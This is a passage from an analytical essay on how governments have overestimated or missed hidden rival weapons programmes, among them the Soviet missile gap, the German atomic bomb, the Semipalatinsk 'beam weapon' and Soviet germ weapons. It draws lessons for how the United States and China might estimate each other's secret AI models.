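In their next major estimate, which they approved in February 1960, the agencies now tried to forecast the force the Soviet Union would probably build instead of the largest one it could build. They also counted launchers instead of missiles, since a missile without a launcher is of little use in a war. They expected 35 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1960, 140 to 200 by mid-1961 and 350 to 450 by mid-1963. The lower figures were based on one factory making missiles, and the higher figures on two.

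In January 1960, before the agencies had formally approved the estimate, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress about the change. He explained that earlier figures had "dealt with theoretical Soviet capability", and he denied that there was a gap. A year earlier, his predecessor had testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Many senators suspected that the administration had made the gap disappear by changing how it measured it.

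On 29 January the Senate questioned the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, at a hearing chaired by Lyndon Johnson, a leading Democrat. Dulles insisted that the lower figures also reflected what the CIA had learned about the Soviet programme, not only a "new yardstick". He said that 15 of the 21 successful long-range tests had taken place in 1959, and described the testing as orderly. The senators remained sceptical after an afternoon of hostile questions.

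The new question was better suited to comparing the two countries, because the United States knew how many missiles it planned to build. The Arms Control Association observes that the public debate had compared those plans with the most the Soviet Union might achieve, which made a gap likely even if the two programmes were equal. But a government also needs to know what its rival could do if it tried its hardest. Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, later argued in a footnote that the estimate should give both the largest possible Soviet force and the probable one. Officials could then have chosen a cautious planning figure without mistaking it for a forecast.

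The forecast of what the Soviet Union would probably do was still far too high. Its lower figure for mid-1961 was 140 launchers, 35 times the actual number.

### The search for launch sites

After the Senate hearing, Dulles ordered a new effort to find the missiles. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on Soviet missile production, reported that nobody had identified an operational launch site and that the equivalent of only ten to twelve full-time analysts had been working on ICBM deployment. The CIA set up a task force of about 30.

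The Air Force had briefed other agencies from a long list of suspected sites without showing them the evidence. A working group from several agencies later reviewed about 95 locations and confirmed one, the known test range at Tyuratam. It rated none of the others as probable and four as possible, could not decide about 12, and judged the rest doubtful or rejected them.

The Air Force believed that the missiles existed and that American intelligence was failing to find them. This was possible because U-2 flights had left large parts of the Soviet Union unphotographed. Inlow countered that, judging by the American missile programme, a force of 500 ICBMs would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. The Soviet Union might hide a few launchers in unphotographed areas, but it would have much more trouble hiding so many workers. The lack of evidence therefore counted more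 heavily against a large force than against a small one.

On 1 May 1960, a U-2 flight nearly settled the question of the missile gap. The pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was on his way to photograph a suspected missile site at Plesetsk, which was in fact the Soviet Union's only operational ICBM base. Soviet air defences shot him down before he got there, and U-2 flights over the country ended.

Without new photographs, the agencies' disagreement grew. Their August 1960 estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes. The CIA's director favored a forecast of 400 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, while the Air Force favored 700 and the Army and Navy favored 200. The State Department took a position between the CIA and the Air Force.

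On the Air Force's figures, by mid-1961 the Soviet Union would be able to damage most bases of the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber force, in its first salvo. On the CIA's figures, it would not be able to do so until late that year. On the Army's and Navy's figures, Soviet missiles in 1961 would be able to cause massive destruction only in cities.

The agencies also disagreed about Soviet aims. In February 1960 most of them thought Moscow wanted enough missiles to deter an American attack and to strike first if it believed one was coming. They expected cost and risk to keep Moscow from seeking a force that could win a nuclear war without suffering unacceptable damage. Major General James Walsh, the Air Force's intelligence chief, believed Moscow would accept nothing less than decisive superiority. Because there was so little evidence about the missiles, an agency's forecast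 could depend heavily on its view of Soviet aims.

### Corona and Penkovsky

Corona, a secret American satellite programme, took over the search in August 1960. Its satellites carried cameras and returned the film to Earth in capsules. The first successful flight produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined, according to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. The pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more territory. A mission in December photographed Plesetsk.

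Analysts also learned of a second-generation missile. In October 1960 a new ICBM exploded on the ground at Tyuratam and killed Marshal Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces, along with many others. Moscow reported that Nedelin had died in an air crash. American analysts slowly pieced together what had happened, and launches early in 1961 confirmed that the Soviet Union was testing the SS-7. Evidence of the newer missile weakened the earlier forecasts' assumption that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6 in large numbers.

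The third source was Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the United States and Britain. In the spring of 1961 he told his handlers that Khrushchev was bluffing and that the Soviet Union could not fire even one or two ICBMs. This was a slight underestimate, since four launchers were operational. He also warned that the country was putting an enormous effort into missiles and that the situation would be different in two or three years.

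Penkovsky's word alone did not persuade the agencies. In June 1961 most of them still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 ICBMs on launchers. The Air Force estimated 120 or more, while the Army and Navy correctly estimated "a few". The drafters admitted they could not tell whether they had found so few missiles because of poor coverage or because few existed.

More photographs arrived over the summer. By September they gave good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBM bases were most likely to be. Photographs covering half the territory would miss a single randomly placed base half the time, but they would miss all of ten such bases only about once in a thousand times. Analysts found five confirmed or possible bases, some still under construction. On 21 September the agencies announced a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers and wrote that the number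 would not rise markedly in the following months.

Even that was several times the true figure. The Air Force dissented again, predicting that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6 until better missiles were ready and then expand its force much faster than the other agencies expected. Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to publicise the missile gap, reported that the estimate had fallen from about 200 ICBMs to well under 50.

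### Forecasts and outcomes

The table compares the main forecasts with what the Soviet Union actually had. The missile outcomes are launcher counts from Parkinson and Potter. Other sources differ slightly. The CIA commentary gives 36 launchers for 1962 instead of 38, and the Arms Control Association counts two deployed ICBMs at the end of 1960 instead of four.

| Date of estimate | Weapon and forecast date | Main forecast | Air Force | Army and Navy | Outcome |
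|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Jet heavy bombers, mid-1959 | About 100 | – | – | Fewer than 100 |
| March 1956 | All heavy bombers, mid-1959 | 700 | – | – | About 200 at most |
| 1957 | All heavy bombers, mid-1960 | 800 | – | 420 to 800 (Army only) | About 200 at most |
| 1958 | Heavy bombers and tankers, mid-1960 | 100 to 200 | – | – | About 200 at most |
| December 1957 | ICBMs, between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | 500 possible | – | – | 4 rising to 38 |
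| February 1960 | ICBMs, mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | 185 | Low end of main range | 4 |
| February 1960 | ICBMs, mid-1963 | 350 to 450 | 640 | Low end of main range | 91 |
| August 1960 | ICBMs, mid-1963 | 400 (CIA) | 700 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | ICBMs, mid-1961 | 50 to 100 | At least 120 | "A few" | 4 |
| June 1961 | ICBMs, mid-1963 | 150 to 300 | 550 | 100 to 200 | 91 |
| September 1961 | ICBMs, at that time | 10 to 25 | – | – | 4 (mid-1961) |

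The agencies' forecasts were more accurate before the Moscow air display and Sputnik than soon afterwards. The 1954 bomber forecast was about right, and the 1956 one was several times too high. In March 1957 the agencies expected the first ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was also about right, but their December forecast was a year or two too early. The Soviet Union did have a new bomber and a working rocket, but analysts treated proof that it could build a weapon as a sign that it would soon build hundreds. Earlier forecasts were not always better, though, since in 1954 the agencies had thought an operational ICBM was unlikely before 1963.

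### Why the forecasts were so high

The missile forecasts collapsed once photographs covered enough of the Soviet Union, so missing evidence clearly allowed the error to last. Policy caused some of the ignorance. Bird and Bird note that Eisenhower stopped U-2 flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control. But missing evidence does not explain why analysts guessed too high instead of too low. The quantile argument does not explain it either, since the figures in these documents were mostly forecasts, and the drafters did not describe them as including a safety margin.

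The services' competition for money is a more specific explanation. Bird and Bird point out that the largest exaggerations came from the Air Force, which operated America's bombers and ICBMs and was therefore the service most likely to benefit from a large Soviet threat. Its missile forecasts were consistently among the highest, while those of its budget rivals, the Army and Navy, were the lowest. The CIA could not simply overrule the services because official rules at the time gave them the main responsibility for military intelligence.

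Self-interest explains why the services' estimates differed better than it explains why they were all too high. The CIA had no missile force to pay for, but its August 1960 forecast was more than four times too high. The State Department had no weapons budget either, and in June 1961 it put the existing Soviet force at 75 to 125, above the main estimate. Even the Army and Navy, which had reason to prefer a small number, forecast twice as many ICBMs for mid-1963 as the Soviet Union turned out to have. All of them had assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6 widely. The Air Force's high figure does not prove that it was insincere, because officers who believed that Moscow wanted superiority would have expected a large force anyway.

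Khrushchev's boasts about missiles probably did more to delay the correction of the American overestimate than to cause the overestimate. He certainly meant to mislead. According to the Arms Control Association, when his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than Americans' belief in Soviet power. His claims influenced the CIA's paper of June 1959, and they were hard to dismiss while nobody could check them. But US intelligence agencies had already written of a possible 500 missiles in December 1957, before he began to claim mass production, and their main forecast then fell while his boasts grew. The air display of 1955 is a better example of a successful deception, because analysts used the inflated count directly.

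Electoral politics mainly affected what the public believed. In October 1960 Senator John F. Kennedy, the Democratic candidate for president, said the Soviet Union would be "ahead of us in those very decisive weapons" in the early 1960s. He had access to lower figures from Eisenhower's officials but preferred the Air Force's higher ones. The first American ICBM had become operational in September 1959, before any Soviet one, and the Soviet Union never had more deployed ICBMs than the United States during the supposed gap. But Kennedy did not invent the danger, because even the forecast that Eisenhower's officials defended was far too high, and the secret figures had been high since 1957, well before the campaign. By then the estimates had begun to affect American weapons programmes, and the missile build-up continued after the gap had disappeared.

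The political pressure that spread the false alarm also helped to correct it. The Senate's attack on Dulles led him to put more analysts on the problem, and Bird and Bird say that criticism of the Eisenhower administration helped to push it towards the U-2 and satellite programmes. Photographs from those programmes ended the alarm.

### The British estimates

British analysts estimated the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately than the Americans did, although they used very similar raw intelligence, and possibly the same, including evidence from radar and, later, Penkovsky's reports. This suggests that thin evidence alone was not enough to produce the large American overestimate. The main difference was in the assumptions that analysts in each country brought to the evidence.

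British estimates of Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missiles were poor for most of the same period, so the British record on ICBMs does not show that they had a better method. British analysts had every reason to study the shorter-range missiles carefully, because these could reach Britain from Soviet territory. An assumption that happened to suit the ICBM programme evidently did not guarantee good estimates of other missiles, and both countries' intelligence services were somewhat conservative in their thinking. Britain was not building its own ICBMs, so no British service needed a large Soviet ICBM force to justify its budget. That may have helped British estimates of the ICBM force, but the poor record on shorter-range missiles makes it hard to say how much.

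Disagreements within the American government also suggest that uncertainty alone did not determine the estimates. In August 1960 the agencies had much the same evidence, but their missile forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 to 700. In 1957 the Army looked at the same bomber factories as the other agencies and noticed that they were making only two or three Bisons a month. Uncertainty made any of these figures defensible, but an agency's choice depended on what it thought the Soviet Union wanted, how much weight it gave to current production, and perhaps what it wanted to buy.

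## Other hidden programmes that were overestimated or missed

Soviet bombers and missiles were hard to count in the 1950s, but they had to sit at airfields and launch sites, where cameras could eventually photograph them. Research is easier to hide, and an AI model in internal use is closer to a research programme than to a missile. Governments and their advisers have exaggerated some secret research. Allied scientists feared a German atomic bomb that Germany was not building, and a retired American general mistook a Soviet rocket laboratory for a beam weapon. Governments have also missed secret research, including the Soviet atomic bomb, a network of Soviet germ-weapons institutes and Iraq's attempts to enrich uranium.

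### The German atomic bomb

German scientists were the first to split uranium, in 1938, and Germany had some of the world's leading physicists. Scientists who had left Europe for the United States, such as Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, were extremely worried. Many people believed Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory of the American bomb project, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American bombs were due. Compton had no intelligence about German work. He assumed that Germany was following the timetable his own scientists thought possible and had started earlier. His memo also argued for speeding up his own project, although his fear seems to have been genuine.

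Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, was more careful. In *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, Bush (1942) thought it highly improbable that Germany could use an atomic bomb in 1943, but entirely possible that it was six months or a year ahead. He knew that Germany had begun work in 1939 and was taking heavy water, which is useful in reactors, from occupied Norway. Beyond that, he told the Secretary of War, "almost no real information is available". He could inspect the American programme, and his forecast for it was accurate. He thought the United States had a good chance of producing bombs by the middle of 1945, and it tested its first in July of that year.

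Germany had stopped competing by the time Compton wrote. In 1942, as the Americans moved from research to production, German officials decided that a bomb would take an immense effort that Germany could not manage during the war. They also thought it extremely unlikely that the Americans would succeed. Each government was hiding its work from the other, and Compton and the German officials each expected the other side to reach the same conclusion as their own. As a result, he overestimated the German programme and they underestimated the American one.

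British intelligence, which had better sources in Germany than the Americans did, concluded by the end of 1943 that the German project was making no real progress. It found the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's most famous physicist, too easy to trace, and it saw no sign of large factories. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but he would not consider the matter settled until someone had explained away repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material. Groves was right that a search can miss things, but failing to find large factories is strong evidence against a programme that needs them, and he knew better than anyone how much industry a bomb required.

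The Alsos mission, a group of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies into Europe, settled whether Germany had an atomic bomb. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, read captured documents, inspected laboratories, questioned scientists and had river water tested for radioactivity. In November 1944 he concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves was not entirely convinced until the Allies had seized the remaining German scientists and materials in the spring of 1945. By then the American project, which had started out of fear of a German bomb, no longer depended on that fear. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos once it was clear that there was no race.

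### The beam weapon at Semipalatinsk

Major General George Keegan was head of US Air Force intelligence until January 1977. For several years he had tried to persuade the CIA that the Soviet Union was developing a charged-particle beam weapon, which would destroy missile warheads with subatomic particles fired at close to the speed of light. After he retired, he made his case in public. Robinson (1977) set out the evidence in *Article on Soviet Beam Weapons*, published in the trade magazine *Aviation Week*, relying largely on unnamed officials who agreed with Keegan.

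Keegan's team had gathered its evidence from satellites, published Soviet physics papers and visits between Soviet and Western physicists. Most of the controversy concerned one site, about 35 miles south of Semipalatinsk in Soviet Central Asia. Foreign visitors toured the site in September 1992 and learned that the Soviet Union had used it to test nuclear rocket engines, which use a reactor to heat hydrogen and expel it as exhaust. *The Death-Beam Gap* (Pike, 1992) went through the evidence from the site item by item.

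| What American satellites detected | How Keegan's side explained it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| A building 700 feet long, reportedly with walls 10 feet thick | It held an accelerator and its power sources | A hall for testing three reactors |
| Steel segments for underground spheres about 18 metres across | The spheres would capture energy from nuclear explosions | Storage tanks for liquid hydrogen |
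| Tank cars of liquid hydrogen | The hydrogen served the tubes that carried the beam | Deliveries to the storage tanks |
| Rings of sensors around the building | They tracked the beam or measured its impact | Radiation monitors |
| Large flames of burning hydrogen | They were a by-product of beam tests | Exhaust from the reactors |

Every item fitted a beam weapon, but an item is evidence for one only if it would be less likely at some other kind of site. Keegan's team tried to strengthen the case by listing seven technologies that the weapon would need and arguing that Soviet scientists had mastered each one. Suppose each of those arguments had a 70 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all seven were right would be about 8 per cent. Even at 90 per cent each, it would be only 48 per cent. Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency,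 made the same criticism when he said that a single worst-case assumption might be right, but a conclusion that depended on a whole group of them never was.

Physicists and the CIA's nuclear experts proposed about 20 other explanations, including a test site for civilian reactors, which was close to the truth. The Air Force disproved them all "at least to USAF satisfaction", an official told Robinson. Pike found no sign that anyone had suggested the correct explanation, nuclear rockets. The United States had cancelled its own nuclear rocket programme before the Soviet tests began, and Moscow had not announced one. Soviet secrecy also contributed, because the site's managers scheduled reactor tests for when American photographic satellites would not be observing the site. The suspicion wasn't completely groundless, since Soviet scientists also used a reactor there in laser experiments.

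The government rejected Keegan's beam weapon claim, so it is a poor example of an inflated government estimate. A panel of the Air Force's scientific advisers turned down nearly all of his hypotheses, and President Jimmy Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency all denied that there had been a breakthrough. The claim still had some effect. Pike argues that the public alarm gave the Carter administration the political impetus to expand its own research on beam weapons and lasers, and he lists three large projects that began between 1978 and 1980. Their timing fits his argument, but it does not show how much smaller the programme would have been without Keegan.

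The rumour even reached the Soviet Union. A visitor in 1992 heard that young Russian scientists had been thrilled to be sent to Semipalatinsk in the 1980s because they expected to work on "Keegan's beam".

### Biological weapons on both sides

On 25 November 1969 the United States announced the end of its offensive biological weapons programme. It destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The Soviet Union at first opposed a British proposal to ban such weapons by treaty, changed its position in 1971, and joined the resulting Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

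The Soviet Union then broke the Biological Weapons Convention for nearly two decades. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, the latter hidden under the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Western governments did not know the programme's full size until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Of all the cases here, this one most resembles hidden AI research, because the work took place in laboratories that could have had an innocent purpose, and insiders rather than photographs revealed its scale.

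Some Soviet officials thought the United States was cheating too, and American intelligence had encouraged that belief. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, describes how Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general secretly working for the United States, passed on false information that the Americans had a clandestine biological programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in their history of the Soviet programme, call this operation "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports the same book's claim that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the United States was doing so.

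It is hard to tell how sincere the belief was. CISSM's *Russian Disinformation Campaigns re Biological Weapons in the Putin Era* describes how the Soviet government had been making false allegations about American biological weapons almost continuously since 1949. Its public accusations are therefore nearly worthless as evidence of what it privately thought. The Soviet programme was also decades old by 1969, so a belief about American cheating could not have started it, though it might have caused the programme to expand. Scientists who were breaking a treaty would probably also have wanted to think that the other side broke it first.

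There are also reasons to think some of the belief was real. Polyakov's false reports reached Soviet intelligence through a secret channel it had reason to trust, and Moscow had not invented them for propaganda. Moscow also spent money on expanding anthrax production, which a propaganda claim would not have required. But it might have paid for the same expansion to gain an advantage if it believed the Americans had disarmed, so the spending fits either view.

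Leitenberg and Zilinskas relied more on interviews with former Soviet scientists and others than on declassified records. Scientists can report what their superiors told them, but according to National Defense University's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, it was the Politburo and the General Staff that decided to build the new programme. Some of the leadership's internal papers have since become public. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes leaders debating how to cover up the programme and rejecting Western protests. These leaders knew they were violating the treaty, but they could still have believed that the Americans were violating it too. The most likely explanation is that many scientists and some officials sincerely believed in an American programme, and that the leadership found this belief useful whether or not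 they held it themselves.

Both American secrecy and American disinformation contributed to this overestimate. The United States had truthfully announced that it was stopping, while its intelligence services were supplying false evidence that it hadn't. A government that plants false reports about its research makes its true statements harder to believe.

### The Soviet atomic test of 1949

After the Second World War, American officials had very little information about Soviet atomic research. The intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, Groves predicted it would take 20 years, and President Harry Truman thought the Soviet Union would "never" match the American achievement, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The historian Vince Houghton writes that this was almost four years before the consensus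 date.

These guesses were too late, which suggests that uncertainty does not always lead cautious officials to assume the worst. Groves is the most striking example. In 1944 he would not rule out a German bomb even after British intelligence had found no sign of one, yet soon afterwards he predicted that the Soviet Union would need two decades to build its own. He had little reliable information in either case, but he had a lower opinion of the Soviet Union as a rival. American scientists regarded German physicists as their equals or betters, and few American officials thought as highly of Soviet industry.

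Houghton, as summarised by Jackson in *Book Review Roundtable*, has a different explanation for why American intelligence did better on Germany than on the Soviet Union. Groves ran the effort against Germany from a single office, while nobody had comparable authority over the effort against the Soviet Union. Central control may well have helped, but Goudsmit could also enter German laboratories behind an invading army, which nobody could do in the Soviet Union. British intelligence had reached the right answer on Germany a year before Goudsmit did, without entering any laboratories.

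### Soviet missiles in the 1960s

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter doubted the popular theory that American overestimates were driving an arms race. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), he tested it by collecting every long-range forecast of Soviet missiles and bombers in the Secretary of Defense's annual statements from 1962 onwards. He could check 51 of them against what the Soviet Union had deployed by the middle of 1972. He used these statements instead of intelligence estimates because the Secretary gave precise ranges, used them to justify American weapons programmes, and had said that his high figures were above the highest in the national estimates. Any safety margin that officials were adding should therefore have appeared in the statements.

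| Weapon | Forecasts | Middle of range too high | Top of range too high | Average middle figure, as a share of the actual number | Average top figure, as a share of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 2 | 67% | 80% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 74% | 84% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 91% | 98% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 77% | 87% |
| All | 51 | 2 | 9 | – | – |

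The bottom of the range was never too high. If the middle figures had been true medians, about 25 of the 51 should have been too high.

These percentages understate the error because many of the missiles in each forecast were already in place or under construction when the Secretary made it. Wohlstetter therefore also compared the predicted increase with the actual one. On average, the Soviet Union added three times as many ICBMs and twice as many submarine-launched missiles as the middle forecast predicted.

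In the earliest forecast, from February 1962, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara predicted that the Soviets would have 350 to 650 ICBMs by mid-1967. The actual number, about 570, was within that range. But in 1965, when the Soviets had about 200, McNamara said there was no indication that Moscow wanted a force as large as America's. The number of operational Soviet launchers then rose from 340 to 720 in a single year. In January 1968 his department predicted that the growth would slow, and its forecast for 1972 was again far too low.

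Wohlstetter attributes much of this to American ideas about what the Soviet Union needed. Many American strategists thought a couple of hundred missiles were enough to threaten an enemy's cities and assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. Commentators also read short pauses in construction as a sign that the build-up was ending, though bad weather or the arrival of a better missile might have caused them.

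His figures are strong evidence against the claim that the United States always overestimated, but weaker evidence that it generally tended to underestimate. The 51 forecasts are not independent, since the same department repeated the same assumption year after year, and they begin just after the missile gap ended. A count that began in 1956 would have included some very large overestimates.

The error came mainly from American officials misjudging how many more launchers the Soviet leaders would decide to build, rather than from hidden weapons. By the 1960s satellites could photograph missile sites, and estimates of the launchers already started were, on average, within 3 per cent of the truth. With AI, a government would have to estimate both the model a rival already has and the ones it will train next, and it might overestimate one and underestimate the other.

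### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected its declared nuclear facilities. In the 1980s Iraq was also secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. One of its methods was electromagnetic separation, which Vannevar Bush's 1942 report had included among the routes to an American bomb and which the United States later abandoned as inefficient. Few foreign analysts expected anyone to revive it. Inspectors discovered the programme in 1991, after defeat in the Gulf War forced Iraq to give them much greater access.

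*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* notes that Iraq had misled the IAEA's inspectors before the war. Inspections of declared sites have almost no chance of detecting work at undeclared ones, so clean reports should have lowered suspicion only slightly, but they reassured people far more than that.

### Overestimates and underestimates compared

| What was hidden | What observers estimated | What was true | Error |
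|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic research, 1942 | Up to a year ahead (Bush), or up to two years (others) | Research, but no effort to build a bomb | Too high |
| American atomic bomb, 1942 | Extremely unlikely to succeed (German officials) | First test in July 1945 | Too low |
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1945 to 1949 | Most probably 1953 (American agencies) | First test in August 1949 | Too low |
| Future Soviet missiles and bombers, 1962 to 1971 | 51 American forecasts | Middle figure too high in only two | Too low |
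| Site near Semipalatinsk, 1977 | A beam weapon (Keegan, but not the US government) | A test site for nuclear rockets | Too high |
| American biological weapons after 1969 | A continuing secret programme (some Soviet officials) | The programme had ended | Too high |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1970s and 1980s | A smaller programme (Western governments) | Five military facilities and nearly 50 other sites | Too low |
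| Iraqi uranium enrichment before 1991 | Its main effort went unnoticed | Several secret methods under development | Too low |

The table has more underestimates than overestimates, but a different choice of cases could reverse that. Political scientists have tried to solve this problem by examining many programmes at once. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of a study that Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount published in 2014, set out to catalogue and compare American failures to predict foreign nuclear weapons programmes. It describes an uneven record, in which the United States overestimated the progress of some countries and underestimated that of others.

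Alex Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher, spent several years comparing American, British, West German and East German estimates of nuclear programmes during the Cold War. He reported in Good Authority in 2018 that the American and British estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time, while continental European agencies were wrong about half the time. Among the errors since the 1960s, underestimates were ten times as common as overestimates.

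Bollfrass's later article, *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, acknowledges that earlier studies of American forecasts found a tendency to overestimate. The studies may be counting different things. Many countries that could have built nuclear weapons never did, so a study of forecasts about who would build them could easily find too many warnings, while a study of forecasts about how far existing programmes had progressed could find too few. For hidden AI models, forecasts of progress are the closer comparison, because nobody doubts that the leading American and Chinese developers are trying to build better ones.

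The article compares how American, British and West German agencies assessed India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s, and it shows that one agency can both overestimate and miss the same country's programme. In July 1965 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee thought India could test a nuclear device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to, which was too soon. In 1969 it thought India was unlikely to start a weapons programme in the next five years, and it promised ministers at least six months' warning of a full-scale test. British intelligence gave no such warning before India exploded a device in May 1974. The committee had allowed that India might stage a small demonstration at short notice, and in December 1973 it correctly said that India might develop "peaceful" nuclear explosives.

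Estimates of North Korea's missile programme went through a similar reversal. In 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld said that several emerging missile states could deploy ICBMs within five years, a claim the Arms Control Association criticises as worst-case analysis. North Korea first tested one in 2017. By then officials were apparently underestimating the programme. Bollfrass cites a newspaper report that they had told President Donald Trump he had at least four years to stop North Korea from developing a missile that could reach an American city. Bollfrass adds that warnings from decades earlier had been about right.

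Bollfrass found that the agencies he studied did not habitually exaggerate the risk that a country would seek nuclear weapons, except when they expected an arms race. An analyst who thinks a country must respond to its rival will tend to assume that it is responding. American and Chinese officials already describe AI as a race, so their agencies may be more prone to overestimates than his general figures suggest.

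He also found that agencies assessed larger and more complex nuclear programmes less accurately, even though large programmes leave more evidence. Agencies did better where international inspections were strict. They also learned from the restrictions a government refused to accept, because the refusals suggested which options it wanted to keep.

### Which errors become famous

Writers on intelligence usually choose estimates that preceded a war, a surprise attack or a political scandal. Bollfrass argues that this gives a false picture, because legislative inquiries and journalists expose failures and have little reason to report that an agency was right. He considers the 2003 estimate on Iraq, one of the best known in history, a major exception.

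An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose agencies make 1,000 estimates, of which 923 are about right, 70 are too low and 7 are too high. If historians write about every overestimate but only one underestimate in ten, readers will find seven errors in each direction. They might conclude that agencies are usually wrong and err equally often in both directions, even though most of the estimates were about right and underestimates were ten times as common as overestimates.

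During the missile gap controversy, American agencies predicted too many Soviet ICBMs but too few of the shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe. Wohlstetter calculates that, for 1963, the two errors roughly cancelled out. American politicians argued about the missiles that could reach the United States, and the underestimate has been forgotten.

Garthoff lists other errors of the 1950s that never became public controversies. American agencies expected too many Soviet submarines and fighters, and an aircraft carrier force that did not appear. They underestimated Soviet military spending, medium bombers and enriched uranium production. They also underestimated the size of the Soviet armed forces early in the decade and overestimated it late in the decade. The errors on this list go in both directions and show no obvious bias.

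Even a complete search of the archives would miss some cases. A hidden programme counts as an underestimate only after a test, a defector or an inspector reveals it, and a false alarm counts as an overestimate only after someone shows that nothing was there. The Soviet biological programme stayed largely hidden until 1989, and until 1992 nobody could say for certain what the buildings at Semipalatinsk were. Programmes that governments hid and then abandoned may never be counted. So the selection of famous cases is a good reason to doubt that agencies usually exaggerate, but it does not prove that they usually underestimate.

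### After a surprise

An agency's previous mistake may also influence its next one. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 embarrassed the American agencies, and they soon began to overestimate. In April 1950 they forecast that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by the middle of 1954, which Garthoff calls somewhat inflated, and in November they raised the figure to 245. In August the CIA believed that the Soviet Union already had 25 bombs, but Garthoff writes that it had no stockpile of ready weapons that year. The agencies also became more pessimistic about Soviet intentions. In April the CIA had judged that even 200 bombs would not necessarily lead Moscow to attack, but it abandoned that view two months later under pressure from the military agencies and the State Department.

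Part of this increase was justified. When a country builds a bomb four years earlier than its rivals expected, they should raise their estimates of what it can do next. They overcorrect if they raise them further than the evidence supports. The surprise of 1949 can't explain all of what followed, because the Korean War, which began in June 1950, also made Soviet intentions look more threatening. But the forecast of 200 bombs came before the war.

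Wohlstetter sees the same pattern in the missile gap. In 1957, before Sputnik, American analysts discovered that the Soviet Union could test an ICBM sooner than they had thought, and Sputnik then drew public attention to the error. The agencies overcorrected, replacing a roughly correct date for the first operational Soviet ICBMs with one that was too early. After the missile gap turned out to be imaginary, that conspicuous mistake encouraged a shift towards underestimates.

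People can also use an old surprise to argue for a new threat. *Aviation Week*'s article on the beam weapon noted that Vannevar Bush had told the Senate in 1945 that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket was impossible. It reported that some observers saw an ominous parallel with the physicists who doubted Keegan. Bush's mistake showed that experts could be wrong, but it was no evidence that the Soviet Union had a beam weapon. Iraq's deception before 1991 was better evidence about Iraq in 2002 because the same government was in power, but it couldn't show what that government was hiding in 2002.

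The 1960s are the main difficulty for this explanation. Soviet missile deployments exceeded the American forecast year after year, yet Wohlstetter found no sign that forecasters systematically learned from their errors, let alone overcorrected. The difference may be publicity. The atomic test and Sputnik were sudden, widely reported events that quickly became political issues. The missile build-up was gradual, and officials could explain away each year's increase as Moscow catching up. If that is right, estimates are most likely to jump when a rival unexpectedly shows the public something impressive, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with an AI model in January 2025.

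## How the United States and China estimate each other's AI

Neither Washington nor Beijing has published an estimate of the other's hidden lead. American agencies and congressional committees keep their most sensitive findings classified, and the Chinese government does not publish an annual threat assessment. Outsiders have to rely on the unclassified American assessments, official tests of released Chinese models, an article by China's intelligence chief, and many statements by politicians, companies and journalists. Some of these sources are alarming, but they do not show that the intelligence services are inflating their estimates. Nobody outside government knows those estimates, which could be higher or lower than the public claims.

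### The DeepSeek surprise

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The comparison suggested that China was as dangerous a rival as wartime Germany. But the proposal was a policy recommendation, not an intelligence estimate of China's progress.

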